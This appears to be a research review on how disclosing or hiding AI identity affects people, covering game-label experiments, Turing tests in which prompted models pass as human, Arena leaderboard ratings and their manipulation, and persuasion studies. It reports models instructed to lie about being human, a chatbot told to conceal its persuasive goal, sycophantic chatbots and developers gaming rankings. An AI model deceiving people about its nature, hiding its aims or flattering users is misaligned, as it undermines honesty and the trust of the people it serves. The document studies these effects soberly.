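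Caution did not help players avoid a costly fight. Although prices were lower, the "optimal" label made it 4.6 percentage points less likely that both sides would finish with a profit. Both players can profit by taking turns winning at low prices, and perhaps fewer people tried to arrange this with a machine they thought was trying to beat them.

In the same data, no description changed how fast people responded when the opponent outbid them, so there is no sign that they paid less attention to a supposed AI. But response speed is only a rough measure of effort, especially in a game that requires little skill. The effects of the descriptions did not clearly depend on how often people used AI or what they thought of it.

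#### Do people enjoy playing a computer less?

People who enjoy a game less might also try less. In *Game AI Not Fun?*, Ito (2026) reviewed 20 studies that compared human and computer opponents and combined 25 results from nine of them. People responded more positively or strongly to human opponents, by an average of 0.63 standard deviations (95% interval 0.32 to 0.94). This average combines pleasure, excitement and motivation. For motivation alone, the outcome with the most studies, the difference was 0.44.

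Only part of this is an effect of the label. In three of the nine studies the opponents actually differed, and two of those three supplied 14 of the 25 results, including the largest ones. The other six studies varied only what people believed, and their simple average is about 0.46, which is still a substantial difference.

The finding may not apply to today's AI, since most of the studies told people that they were playing "a computer". By Ito's count, only one of the nine used the term "AI". In that study, the odds that someone chose to play the same opponent again were about three times higher if they thought it was human. But the same researchers had found almost no difference in three earlier experiments that also offered a rematch, so one clear result is weak evidence.

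The evidence that people try less against a computer is even weaker. In two of the studies, players reported slightly more motivation, such as wanting to win, against humans. The differences were 0.25 and 0.28 standard deviations, and either could be due to chance. Ito did not collect results on how well people played. Someone can find a computer dull and still play their best against it, particularly if a rating or a prize depends on the game.

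### From small bonuses to expert play

None of these experiments used experts, and little money was at stake. The largest possible bonus in the bargaining game was £3.06, and the 100-point prize in the auction was worth 20 pence, so acting on prejudice cost participants little. Larger stakes would give people a stronger reason to notice when their prejudice costs them money, as the selectors did once they could see which candidates were bots. But larger stakes would not help someone who is sure that the AI is the worse partner and never tests that belief.

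Some of the penalty can't carry over to games such as Go and StarCraft II, because players in a two-player contest don't owe each other a fair share that they could withhold. Diplomacy and commercial negotiation are much closer to the bargaining experiment. If disclosure had reduced Cicero's average score in the 2022 league by the same 18%, the score would have fallen from 25.8% to about 21%, still well above an equal share of 14.3%. This is only an illustration, because six Diplomacy players have far more ways to act against a seventh than two people dividing 12 points have to act against each other.

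The label is also different in an announced match, where a professional sees a famous name and knows its record. Laboratory participants usually read a few neutral words. The closest label in these experiments is "trained to play optimally", which made people hold back when the plain word "AI" did not. Go professionals reportedly avoid fights with a program in a similar way. Disclosure might therefore raise the score of a strong AI with a reputation, at least until people find a weakness and start looking for fights.

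There are signs of a penalty outside the laboratory too. Wang and colleagues cite research showing that drivers are more likely to refuse right of way to self-driving cars than to other people. But self-driving cars also drive differently, so drivers may be reacting to that rather than to the label. The comparison between GPT-5.2 and human partners has the same problem. Ferraz and Houf propose a cleaner test on a procurement platform where people already bid against algorithms for real contracts. The platform would vary what it tells bidders about their competitors, and the bidders would be professionals with their own money at risk.

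## Turing tests, where people know an AI may be present

Experimenters tell people what they are facing in a label experiment, but the judges in a Turing test have to work it out, and the result is how often they get it right. The judges know that an AI may be present and are trying to expose it, whereas Cicero's opponents had no such warning.

### One partner or two

The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think. In his original game, an interrogator exchanges written messages with a hidden man and a hidden woman and tries to tell which is the woman, while the man pretends to be her. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often. By that standard, a machine has to do as well as a human impostor. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who are you?*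 that the 70% figure in Turing's article belongs to a separate prediction about machines around the year 2000 and is not the pass mark.

Most researchers now use a simpler standard. A person and an AI both try to seem human, and the AI passes if judges do no better than chance at telling them apart. In the three-party form, the judge talks to both and has to pick the person. In the two-party form, the judge talks to only one and decides whether it is a person or an AI. The pass rate is the share of rounds in which the judge decides the AI is human.

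A 50% pass rate means different things in two-party and three-party tests, because two-party judges may have to guess how common the AIs are. A judge who cannot tell AIs from humans and calls every partner human gives the AI a 100% pass rate in a two-party test. In a three-party test, the same judge has to choose which partner is human, and picks the AI about 50% of the time.

Most early tests of language models involved two parties. Wellyanto and colleagues describe an online game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with a person or a bot. Players identified their partner correctly in 68% of all games, but in only 60% of games against a bot. In another study, judges took GPT-4 with its best prompt for human 49.7% of the time and real people for human 66% of the time, so they could tell the difference to some extent despite GPT-4's near-chance pass rate. *People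 cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* reports a pass rate of 54% after five minutes, but that figure can't justify the title without a comparison to how often judges took real people for human.

It also matters whether judges can ask their own questions. In *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (Zhang, Dellaferrera and colleagues, 2022), people who read finished conversations recognised the AI speakers 47% of the time, while judges who questioned a person and GPT-3.5 live picked out the AI every time. The live judges also had two partners to compare and chose their own topics, so live questioning may not explain the whole difference.

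### Jones and Bergen's experiments

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) tested 126 psychology students at UC San Diego, who received course credit, and 158 workers from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Each person played eight rounds without feedback, four as the interrogator and four as the human partner. The interrogator had up to five minutes with both partners, and a typical round contained eight messages.

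The AI partners were GPT-4.5, GPT-4o, LLaMa-3.1-405B and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. ELIZA was included to check that the judges could spot a weak program. If they were guessing at random, any AI would score 50%, and a pass would mean little.

| AI partner | Pass rate, students | Pass rate, Prolific | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
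| LLaMa without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Every language model was prompted to convince the interrogator that it was human, and was given recent news and some facts that participants would know, such as the current psychology courses. The persona prompt, which two of the models used, added an instruction to act like an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. Jones and Bergen chose this persona and these two models because they had done best in an exploratory study of five prompts and seven models. The 73% therefore comes from the best setup they had found, and an ordinary prompt would probably do worse.

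#### Which questions worked

Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings and experiences in 50%. Only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning. Interrogators did best when they typed something bizarre or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to make a model abandon its instructions. Few tried either, and those who did may have been better judges anyway. Asking about the weather or about human experiences worked worst, perhaps because models are trained on many accounts of experiences such as falling in love.

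People most often based their verdicts on style, such as a typo. But they were most often right when they cited how a partner handled questions or noticed that a partner didn't know something, which was a sign that the partner was human.

#### Why the students did better

Across all six AI partners, the students picked the human in 61% of games, compared with 47% for the Prolific workers. That gap is fairly large, although UC San Diego describes the students as slightly better judges.

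Jones and Bergen suggest that students did better because they had more in common with their human partners and could ask about campus lunch spots or the latest slang. This explanation is plausible but untested. Students also asked more logic and maths questions, but that probably isn't the main reason, because they did better with almost every kind of question. The groups also differed in average age (21 and 39) and in what they got for taking part, and either difference might have affected how much effort people made.

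### Judges who read the difference backwards

Judges trying to tell GPT-4.5 from a person were right 27% of the time over 254 games. If they could not tell the difference, they should have been right half the time, and 27% is too far below that to be chance.

Signal detection theory, a standard way of measuring how well people tell two things apart, makes this easier to interpret. Suppose each partner leaves the judge with an impression of how human they seem, and that these impressions vary from one conversation to the next along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Let *d*′ be how far the average impression of a person lies above the average impression of the AI. The judge picks whichever partner seems more human. The difference between two such impressions has a standard deviation of √2, so

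$$P(\text{correct}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad d' = \sqrt{2}\;\Phi^{-1}\big(P(\text{correct})\big),$$

where Φ is the same normal distribution function as in AlphaStar's rating formula.

| AI partner | Correct choices | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|
| ELIZA | 77% | 1.04 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 64% | 0.51 |
| LLaMa with persona | 44% | −0.21 |
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 27% | −0.87 |

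A *d*′ of zero means that judges can't tell the AI from the person. At −0.87, GPT-4.5 seemed almost as different from a person as ELIZA did, but in the opposite direction. Judges noticed a difference but usually took GPT-4.5 for the human, so 73% of their verdicts were wrong.

Jones and Bergen suggest that judges compare each partner with their own ideas of a person and an AI, and these ideas can be wrong. Some people took ELIZA for the human because they didn't expect an AI to be rude or sarcastic.

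It is debatable whether a system that seems more human than people do has passed a test of indistinguishability. Jones and Bergen reply that people also differ in how human they seem, so an especially convincing person would beat most others too. Their reply is fair, and it means a negative *d*′ needn't reflect anything peculiar to machines. But "people can't tell the difference" still misdescribes the GPT-4.5 result.

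#### An average of zero can hide the same mistake

LLaMa's 56% looks much more like guessing, but the average *d*′ is close to zero partly because the two groups' results offset each other. The students did slightly better than chance at identifying it (*d*′ of about 0.2), while the Prolific workers tended to mistake it for the human (about −0.5).

*Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026) had 36 people judge ChatGPT 5.2 against human partners in Finnish. Segersven and Henttonen expected the model to fail because it had presumably seen much less Finnish than English, and because everyday Finnish differs a lot from the written language. In their final verdicts, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided.

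In 23 of the intermediate judgements, people said one answer must come from a human because it was in colloquial Finnish. They were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided six times. The clue was reasonable, since language had been the best way to catch the impostor in earlier games of this kind, where people imitated members of other social groups. Judges did better when they looked for known strengths and limits of language models, with right answers outnumbering wrong ones by 29 percentage points. When they relied on language, wrong answers led by 35 points.

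The study is less convincing as proof that the model passed. Segersven and Henttonen counted any result not significantly different from chance as a pass, but with 36 verdicts, judges' true accuracy could be anywhere from about a third to two thirds. They also didn't test a weak program like ELIZA to check whether these judges could identify it as a machine.

#### Two rates for the two-party form

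When judges see one partner at a time, *d*′ depends on how often they call people human (*H*) and how often they call the AI human (*F*).

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F)$$

For the GPT-4 test with rates of 66% and 49.7%, this gives 0.42. Judges were poor at telling GPT-4 from humans but did better than chance, even though the pass rate alone might suggest they were guessing.

### Voices

AI systems that hold spoken conversations have done much worse. *Human or Machine?* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recorded short conversations between volunteers and nine voice systems available in 2025, then had 397 people listen and decide whether the second speaker was human. The systems passed as human between 7% and 31% of the time. Listeners recognised real people 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese. Even the comparison most favourable to the machines, 31% against 70%, gives a *d*′ of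 about 1.0, close to ELIZA's in text.

The systems followed the conversation almost as well as people did. Their flat rhythm, misplaced stress, and lack of hesitations and feeling gave them away.

*Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) seems to contradict this. Listeners heard 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls, some in synthetic voices, and were right less than half the time on average. They took pauses and expressive tones as signs of a human, but speech software can now produce both. The most likely reason for the difference is that performing a script is easier than holding a conversation. Li and colleagues had software read scripted dialogues aloud, and listeners judged those voices human more often than they did most of the conversational systems, but less often than real people. Voice systems may have closed some of this gap since 2025.

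### Longer talks and better judges

Because critics could object that five minutes was too short in their first experiments, Jones and Bergen ran another test in which 205 Prolific workers had to keep talking for 15 minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the researchers gave the persona to GPT-5. As in the first experiments, both language models passed, GPT-5 with a pass rate of 59% and LLaMa with 56%. ELIZA's pass rate was 17%.

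The extra time may still have helped the judges a little. Among Prolific workers in the five-minute test, the pass rate had been 65% for LLaMa and 27% for ELIZA. Each drop from those rates is about 1.6 standard errors, so either alone could easily be chance, but both rates fell, as one would expect if longer conversations helped. The fall from GPT-4.5's 76% to GPT-5's 59% is harder to interpret because the model changed too.

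The typical judge in the Finnish games asked only five questions. The games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, but players were also answering someone else's questions during that time, so the length overstates how hard the test was. We still don't know how these systems would perform over hours of real conversation.

Another objection is that the judges were amateurs. In Jones and Bergen's studies, neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots consistently predicted accuracy. But when Li and colleagues tested voices, the people most familiar with AI were right 79% of the time and the least familiar 64%. Neither group of researchers tested people with professional training in spotting AI. Jones and Bergen suggest paying judges for correct answers and letting them practise with feedback, which seems promising because many people relied on misleading clues.

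Judges who know a subject well may also ask better questions. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers in which the model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

### A model told to lie

Jones told UC San Diego that the test is "a game about lying" for the models. The AI has to keep up an invented life, while the human partner only has to be honest. This makes the AI's task harder in one way, but the AI also had help that the human partners lacked, since nobody told them which kind of personality judges find convincing. Jones and Bergen accept that the human partners might have matched GPT-4.5 if they had also played an introverted 19-year-old.

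A more serious version of the objection is that the prompt's writers deserve the credit. Jones and Bergen reply that every AI system needs some instruction, and that developers could train the same behaviour into a model. Without any prompt, a model would fail simply because it would admit to being an AI. They do think it matters that the models failed when told only the goal. Bergen thinks models can appear human but may be less able to work out what that takes.

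The Finnish study suggests this was less true by 2026. Segersven and Henttonen described the experiment to the model and asked it to write the prompt. Its prompt described a casual young adult who forgets details, dodges some questions and avoids sounding like a textbook. The researchers added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answer, which may have helped the model because judges couldn't use length as a clue.

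### Imitation and competence

The oldest dispute is over whether passing shows intelligence. Jones and Bergen's results are good evidence that it doesn't show much. GPT-4.5's pass rate doubled when it was given a persona, although its knowledge and reasoning ability were unchanged. GPT-4o, given the goal but no persona, did no better than a rule-based program from the 1960s. Zhang and colleagues found almost no relationship between how well systems imitated people and how they scored on standard measures of performance.

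Conffab's *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) takes the opposite view. It describes the test as a measure of whether machines have general competence flexible enough to pass as human "to unaware humans", and concludes that they apparently do. But Jones and Bergen's interrogators knew an AI might be present.

Two better arguments support taking a pass seriously. Segersven and Henttonen argue that talking like a member of a community takes competence that people normally acquire by living in it. Jones and Bergen argue that simple tricks can't be enough, because a passing model has to seem more human than about half of the people it faces.

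The strength of these arguments depends on what the judges ask. Passing as human when asked about chess, grief and last night's football shows more than passing in small talk, and most of these judges made small talk. Typical games are good evidence that a prompted model can pass for a stranger in a short text chat, but they are very weak evidence about whether it can negotiate, plan or give sound advice. A very capable model might have to hide its abilities to pass, since judges treat ignorance as a sign that they are talking to a human.

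### Passing among people who suspect nothing

An AI that can fool a suspicious judge should be able to fool someone who isn't looking for an AI more easily. Wellyanto and colleagues partly tested this. They used ten years of one researcher's messages to build a system that imitated him, then had 20 of his friends play a game of spotting an impostor. The friends were suspicious, but believed that all the players were people.

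His friends picked the real man over the AI in 13 of 20 rounds, but 20 rounds are too few to rule out guessing. When asked afterwards whether any player might have been an AI, six of the 20 friends said they had suspected it. That figure is rough because the question itself may have prompted the suspicion. Still, the other 14, who had known the man for years and were looking for a fake, reported no suspicion that it might be a machine.

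People who haven't been asked to identify an AI rarely raise the possibility that they are talking to one. *Are you an AI?* (2026), a study of crisis counselling, found that the share of conversations in which clients suspected AI use rose from 0.8% in June 2024 to 2.6% in March 2025. Most counsellors responded by assuring the client that they were not an AI. People may well have doubts that they never mention.

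#### Whether blinded studies can stay blind

These results suggest that researchers may be able to keep an AI's identity hidden in short text conversations. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) placed undisclosed AI agents in teams with 786 people. When asked afterwards whether their teammates were human or AI, people did no better than chance. However, a computer program could tell accurately from the same conversations, so they contained clues that people could learn to spot. A study that runs for months, or whose participants compare notes, could lose its blinding as AlphaStar's trial did.

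People can also fail to identify the AI and still suspect that one is present. In *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026), 61% of participants in discussions without any AI thought that someone in the group was an AI. For such people, *b* is well above zero even when they face only other people. It is hard to ask participants whether they suspect an AI without planting the idea.

Suspicion that a partner is an AI can distort a comparison between AI and human partners. If people take the AI for the human, as they did with GPT-4.5, they may direct most of their suspicion at the real humans. In the prisoner's dilemma experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, people cooperated less with any partner they thought was a bot. A blinded study could therefore make an AI look better than humans partly because participants treated the humans worse after mistaking them for AIs.

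GPT-4.5 usually failed to pass as human without a persona, so researchers who want to test an assistant blind may have to give it one. A tutor or adviser that writes like a shy teenager might pass as human, but it is not quite the product the researchers set out to test.

An AI's identity is harder to hide in voice and video calls. In *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset* (2026), people had calls with an AI agent without being told it was one. Some noticed within ten seconds because of its facial movements or the lag, others took a minute or two, and some never realised. In such a study, some participants remain blinded while others work out that they are talking to an AI, and those who notice are not a random sample.

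## Chatbot arenas, where people know it is an AI but not which one

In a chatbot arena, users only vote on which of two AI models gave the better answer. They don't have to identify a human, as the judge in a Turing test does, because neither respondent is one.

The largest arena began in 2023 as an academic project called Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena, and is now a company called Arena. By June 2026 it had more than ten million monthly users, who had cast over 82 million votes, according to Arena. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that the company's paid evaluation service has annualised revenue of $100 million. The service's customers include AI developers, so Arena earns money from the kind of company whose models it ranks.

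### How a battle works

On Arena, a user types a prompt and sees answers from two unnamed models. Follow-up questions go to the same two models. The user then votes for one or declares a tie. Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* explains that the site names both models after the vote and picks new ones for the next prompt. Users can also choose two models by name and compare them side by side. Arena collects those votes but leaves them out of the ranking because users can see the names.

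Many people use Arena to chat with a single model that they have picked by name. In March 2026, Arena began converting 10% of these sessions into battles between two randomly chosen models, and it has counted the resulting votes since May, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. Prompts in these sessions tend to be longer and harder than in ordinary battles.

A chatbot arena tells users that they are talking to an AI but hides the brand, so a fan of one company can't vote for its model by name. Hiding the brand doesn't change how people treat AIs in general, such as giving them curt orders or trick questions they wouldn't give a person. Both models get the same treatment, so it probably has little effect on which one wins, but the votes can't show how either would do with someone who thought it was human.

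### From votes to ratings

Arena turns votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking competitors from pairwise results. Each AI model gets a rating *r*, and the probability that users prefer A to B depends only on the difference between the two ratings:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(r_A - r_B)/400}}.$$

Arena chooses the ratings that make the recorded votes most likely, as with AlphaStar's ladder rating. It scales them to the same range as chess ratings, but this does not affect its predictions. Adding 500 points to every model's rating would not change them either.

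Suppose A is rated 100 points above B. The formula gives 1/(1 + 10^(−0.25)) = 1/1.562, so users should prefer A about 64% of the time.

Gaps at the top of the ranking are much smaller than that. In *AI大模型周榜* (2026), the Chinese technology site IT之家 lists Arena's scores for 16–22 November 2026. The last column applies the formula to them:

| Model | Rank | Score | Share of votes the top model should win against it |
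|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1 | 1,527 | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2 | 1,520 | 51% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 3 | 1,513 | 52% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 7 | 1,503 | 53% |
| Kimi K3 | 22 | 1,488 | 56% |

The top model would still lose 44 votes in 100 to the model in 22nd place. Using only direct votes between the top two models, Arena would need about 19,000 to have an 80% chance of telling them apart at the usual 5% significance level. It needs fewer because it also uses indirect evidence from their battles with other models. Indirect evidence is reliable only if preferences are consistent, so that people who prefer A to B and B to C also prefer A to C. This could fail if, say, A and B met mostly on coding questions and B and C mostly on poetry.

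#### Adjusting for length and formatting

Voters may favour an answer because it is long or full of headings and lists. Arena therefore includes differences in style in its rating model and estimates their effects together with the ratings. Suppose chatbot A leads chatbot B by 100 points but usually writes answers twice as long. If doubling the length adds 40 points across all battles, the adjusted gap is 60 points, which corresponds to a 59% preference for A.

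This adjustment can also penalise quality, because a longer answer is sometimes better for being more complete. The effects of style also vary by task. In August 2025, Arena went back to unadjusted ratings for models that search the web because it had noticed that style affected those votes differently.

### How well the blind holds

A user who wants to know which model is answering can ask it. In July 2025, Arena strengthened a filter that uses an AI classifier to find these prompts and discards the votes from those conversations. The discarded votes made up less than 4% of all votes, but the rankings are so close that even a share this small could change them. If two models were equally good and 4% of voters recognised one of them and always chose it, that model would win 52% of the votes and gain 14 points, as much as the November gap between first and third place.

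Recognisable style is harder to filter out. *InterPol* (2026) describes software that can identify which model wrote an anonymous answer from the text alone. *Identifying Models Behind Text-to-Image Leaderboards* (2026) reports the same for pictures, since each image model has a distinctive visual style. Small changes to the pictures make them harder to trace but reduce their quality.

Ordinary users are surely worse at identifying models than purpose-built software. But the site names the models after every vote, which gives regular users the kind of practice with feedback that Jones and Bergen suggested for Turing test judges. Someone who has voted a few hundred times might well recognise a favourite model's style. How often this happens is unclear.

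The larger worry is that someone will deliberately identify a model to push it up or down the ranking. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) and *InterPol* both consider this case. The model's developer has the most obvious motive. Since September 2025, Arena has discarded votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns, which should catch crude attempts but may miss careful ones.

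Models that are not yet public appear under codenames, so users don't learn the maker even after voting. They can still guess, and a user looking for a codenamed model rumoured to come from their favourite company is only partly blinded. A codename can also become a brand. Google's 2025 image model became so popular as "nano-banana" that requests for pictures ended up in Arena's ranking for a different task.

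### Does the maker's name matter?

Arenas need to hide model names only if names affect votes. The direct test is to show people the same answers with no names, real names and swapped names. Two experiments ran similar tests, but both used AI models as judges instead of people, and their results conflict.

In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude judged one another's writing. Names changed the verdicts a great deal; Gemini's preference for text labelled "Claude", for example, rose from 11% to 51%. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had eight AI judges rank answers to 200 medical questions. With names hidden, the judges favoured their own answers by 1.24 places in the ranking. Showing the names reduced this by only 0.09 places, so most of the favouritism did not depend on seeing a label.

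Neither result is much evidence about human voters, who have seen the advertising and may be paying for one of the products. *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content* (Parshakov, Naidenova and colleagues, 2025) found that people judge answers differently once they know an AI wrote them, but that is a reaction to AI in general, not to a brand.

Arena could measure brand bias itself. It already has votes on named pairs from its side-by-side mode, but those voters chose which models to compare, so they may differ from ordinary voters. Showing the names in a small, random share of ordinary battles would avoid this problem. The brand effect would be a model's rating with its name shown minus its rating with its name hidden. Even a name that moved preferences only from 50% to 55% would add 35 points to a model's rating, more than the gap between first and seventh place in November.

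In the converted chats, Arena found that a model did better if it came from the same company as the model the user had been talking to, even though its name was hidden. Users who had picked one of that company's models may like the company's style, or a model may be better at continuing a conversation that another model from the same company began. Arena now estimates and corrects for this advantage, as well as for users' tendency in these chats to vote for the answer on the left.

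### Private tests and published scores

Hiding model names protects the vote, but developers can still choose which results to publish. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined two million battles and found that some developers had privately tested many unreleased versions of a model on Arena and published only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions on the main ranking shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google tested ten between January and March 2025. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which also enters models on Arena, and they acknowledge this in the paper.

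Publishing only the best of several scores inflates it. If *N* versions have scores that vary around the same average *μ* along a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ, the expected best score is

$$E[\text{best}] = \mu + c_N\,\sigma,$$

where *c* is 0.56 for two versions, 1.87 for 20 and 2.25 for 50. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points, which implies a σ of about 27. (A summary in the same paper gives 100 points for ten versions, which doesn't match.)

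LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the researchers chose the spread of scores arbitrarily. LMArena estimates that 50 tests with 3,000 votes produce a gain of about 11 points, which shrinks towards zero as new votes come in. By the same formula, a gain of 11 points implies a σ of about 5.

The two sides seem to be measuring different things. Chance alone would give scores based on 3,000 votes a standard deviation of about 6 points, so LMArena's figure is roughly the gain that luck would produce if all the versions were equally good, and that gain would disappear with fresh votes. If the versions really differ, the best one would stay ahead. LMArena sees this as good because it helps developers find their best model. But that model is the one Arena's voters like most, and a company that tries 27 versions can fit their tastes more closely than a company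 that tries one.

Singh and colleagues also entered the same model twice under different labels. The two entries scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena replied that the margins of error overlap, and the 17-point gap is indeed unremarkable at 1.1 standard errors. But a developer who published the better of two identical entries with those margins would still gain about 6 points on average. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. That gap is 2.2 standard errors, which is harder to attribute to chance.

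#### Access to users' prompts

Developers also learn from each test what Arena's users ask. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the data, while 83 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, together received 30%. They also trained models with different amounts of Arena data. Raising its share of the training mix from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 Arena-style questions, from 23.5% to 49.9%.

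LMArena points out that an AI grades ArenaHard, so the result doesn't show that the gain would be the same with human voters. Singh and colleagues note that ArenaHard scores correlate very closely with Arena's ranking. That correlation is weaker support than it looks, because it comes from comparing many different models and may not hold for one trained specifically on this kind of question.

#### What Arena changed

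The two sides also disagree about whether the private tests were secret. LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran the site, had announced that developers could test unreleased models anonymously, receive the results privately and withdraw at any time. In its reply, LMArena promised to state explicitly that every developer may test several versions. The general practice thus seems to have been public, but the permission to test several versions, which matters most for selection, had apparently not been clear.

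Another problem is that users may rate a different model from the one the public gets. Willison (2025) quotes Arena's April 2025 statement that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena then added the publicly available version and published more than 2,000 battles for people to inspect.

In its reply to Singh and colleagues, LMArena offered to mark a score as provisional if the developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel. Under a broader rule it introduced in September 2025, any score a model earned anonymously is "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the released version. This is a good remedy for lucky scores, because the new votes come after the developer has chosen which version to release.

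Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the site's current policy, also requires developers who want a score published before general release to confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. Arena removes the model from the ranking if they differ. It also keeps a public list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had counted 205 models that stopped appearing in battles without notice, compared with 47 officially listed.

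Their two main demands were that Arena publish every score and limit how many versions a developer can test, perhaps to three at once. Under the current policy, developers may test as many versions as the system can handle, and Arena does not publish the scores of versions they decide not to release.

### Preference and correctness

Arena's scores are good evidence of which chatbot its users prefer for the questions they choose to ask. These users are not a random sample of the public, and their questions may not resemble other people's work. The Decoder reports that Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI and Tesla engineer, became suspicious of the ranking when a Gemini model he had found disappointing came first by a wide margin. A Claude model he considered among the best for everyday use ranked much lower. One engineer's experience is weak evidence against a large number of votes, but he and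 the voters can both be right if his tasks were unlike theirs.

A harder problem is that voters can reward a correct answer only if they recognise it. Surge AI, a data vendor with a commercial interest in the matter, claims that voters skim for two seconds, check nothing and pick whatever looks impressive. "Two seconds" is probably an exaggeration, but even conscientious voters often ask about things they don't know, so they may not recognise a correct answer.

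Suppose model A answers 90% of questions correctly and model B 80%, with independent errors. Only A is right on 18% of questions, and only B on 8%. If voters always recognize the correct answer when only one model is right, and otherwise split evenly, A wins 55% of the votes and leads by 35 rating points. If they recognize it only one time in five, A wins 51% and leads by 7 points. That lead is no larger than the November gap between first and second place, even though A makes half as many mistakes, and a slightly more agreeable style could put B ahead.

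In June 2026 Arena introduced a ranking for AI agents, which carry out longer tasks, based on signals other than votes, such as whether users download the resulting files, express disapproval or ask for another attempt. People probably take more care over a file they intend to use than over a vote, but they can still download a spreadsheet without noticing that its formulas are wrong.

None of these rankings includes people as contestants. Bradley–Terry ratings are relative, and no votes compare a model with a person, so a score of 1,527 cannot be used to rank a model above or below a human expert. Arena could enter human experts in its battles, but it would have to hide which contestants were human and delay the models' answers until a person had time to write one.

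## Persuasion, comfort and advice from labelled and unlabelled AI

The studies below measure changes in participants' own opinions, feelings, purchases or trust in advice, whereas arena voters only compare two answers. Because the participants both interact with the AI and provide the measurements, separate blind judges can't remove the bias.

### The words and their source

An AI can do better or worse than a person for two reasons. It writes different words, and people value the same words differently depending on who they think wrote them. Let *R*(*w*, *s*) be the average result when *w* wrote the words and participants believe that *s* did, where each is an AI or a human (H). The difference between an openly labelled AI and an openly labelled human is then

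$$R(\text{AI},\text{AI}) - R(\text{H},\text{H}) = \underbrace{R(\text{AI},\text{H}) - R(\text{H},\text{H})}_{\text{quality of the words}} + \underbrace{R(\text{AI},\text{AI}) - R(\text{AI},\text{H})}_{\text{value of the source}}.$$

A disclosed trial measures the combined effect of the quality of the AI's words and the value people place on their source. A blinded trial measures only the quality of the words, provided that all participants believe their partner is human. A label experiment, which presents the same AI-written words under different source labels, measures only the value of the source. That value is also the disclosure effect, *D*, if people who are told nothing assume they are dealing with a human.

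"Quality" here means only that the words work. They may be untrue.

### Political messages and chatbots

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read a message by GPT-4o in favour of a little-discussed policy, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. The researchers labelled the same text as written by an expert AI or by a human policy expert, or left it unlabelled. Support rose by an average of 9.7 points out of 100. It rose 1.0 point less with the AI label than with the human label (95% interval from 2.9 less to 0.8 more), and by almost the same amount with the AI label as with no label.

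This rules out a large penalty, but losing nearly 3 points out of 10 would still matter to a campaign. When the researchers excluded people who didn't believe the label, the gap grew to 1.8 points, just short of statistical significance.

Some earlier experiments had found a clear penalty for AI labels. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes one in which people judged arguments less persuasive when the label named an AI. Such ratings measure people's opinion of an argument, whereas Gallegos and colleagues compared support for the policy before and after the message. The two measures can differ because people may think poorly of a message that  changed their minds.

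Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested live conversation. Their 1,500 British participants each discussed a policy with the same chatbot, which argued for one side. Only the notice on the screen differed:

| Notice | Average shift towards the chatbot's side |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label, plus the chatbot's goal and instructions | 6.3 points |

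The AI label made no difference, but 98–99% of participants in every group said afterwards that they had talked to an AI. Their belief that they faced an AI (*b*) was close to 1 even without a label, so the result is little evidence of how people value the source.

The longer notice changed what people knew about the chatbot (*k*). They learned that it was trying to persuade them, how it would do so, and that it had instructions to hide its goal. The experiment can't separate the effects of these three pieces of information. Part of the drop may be a reaction to the concealment, and an honest campaign would have no concealment to disclose.

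Other warnings have worked less well. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,800 people were asked to discuss a personal dispute with a chatbot instructed to treat their actions as justified. A banner saying the chatbot was an AI, or that it tended to flatter, changed what people thought of it but not its influence on them. People may resist a campaign more readily than a chatbot that agrees with them.

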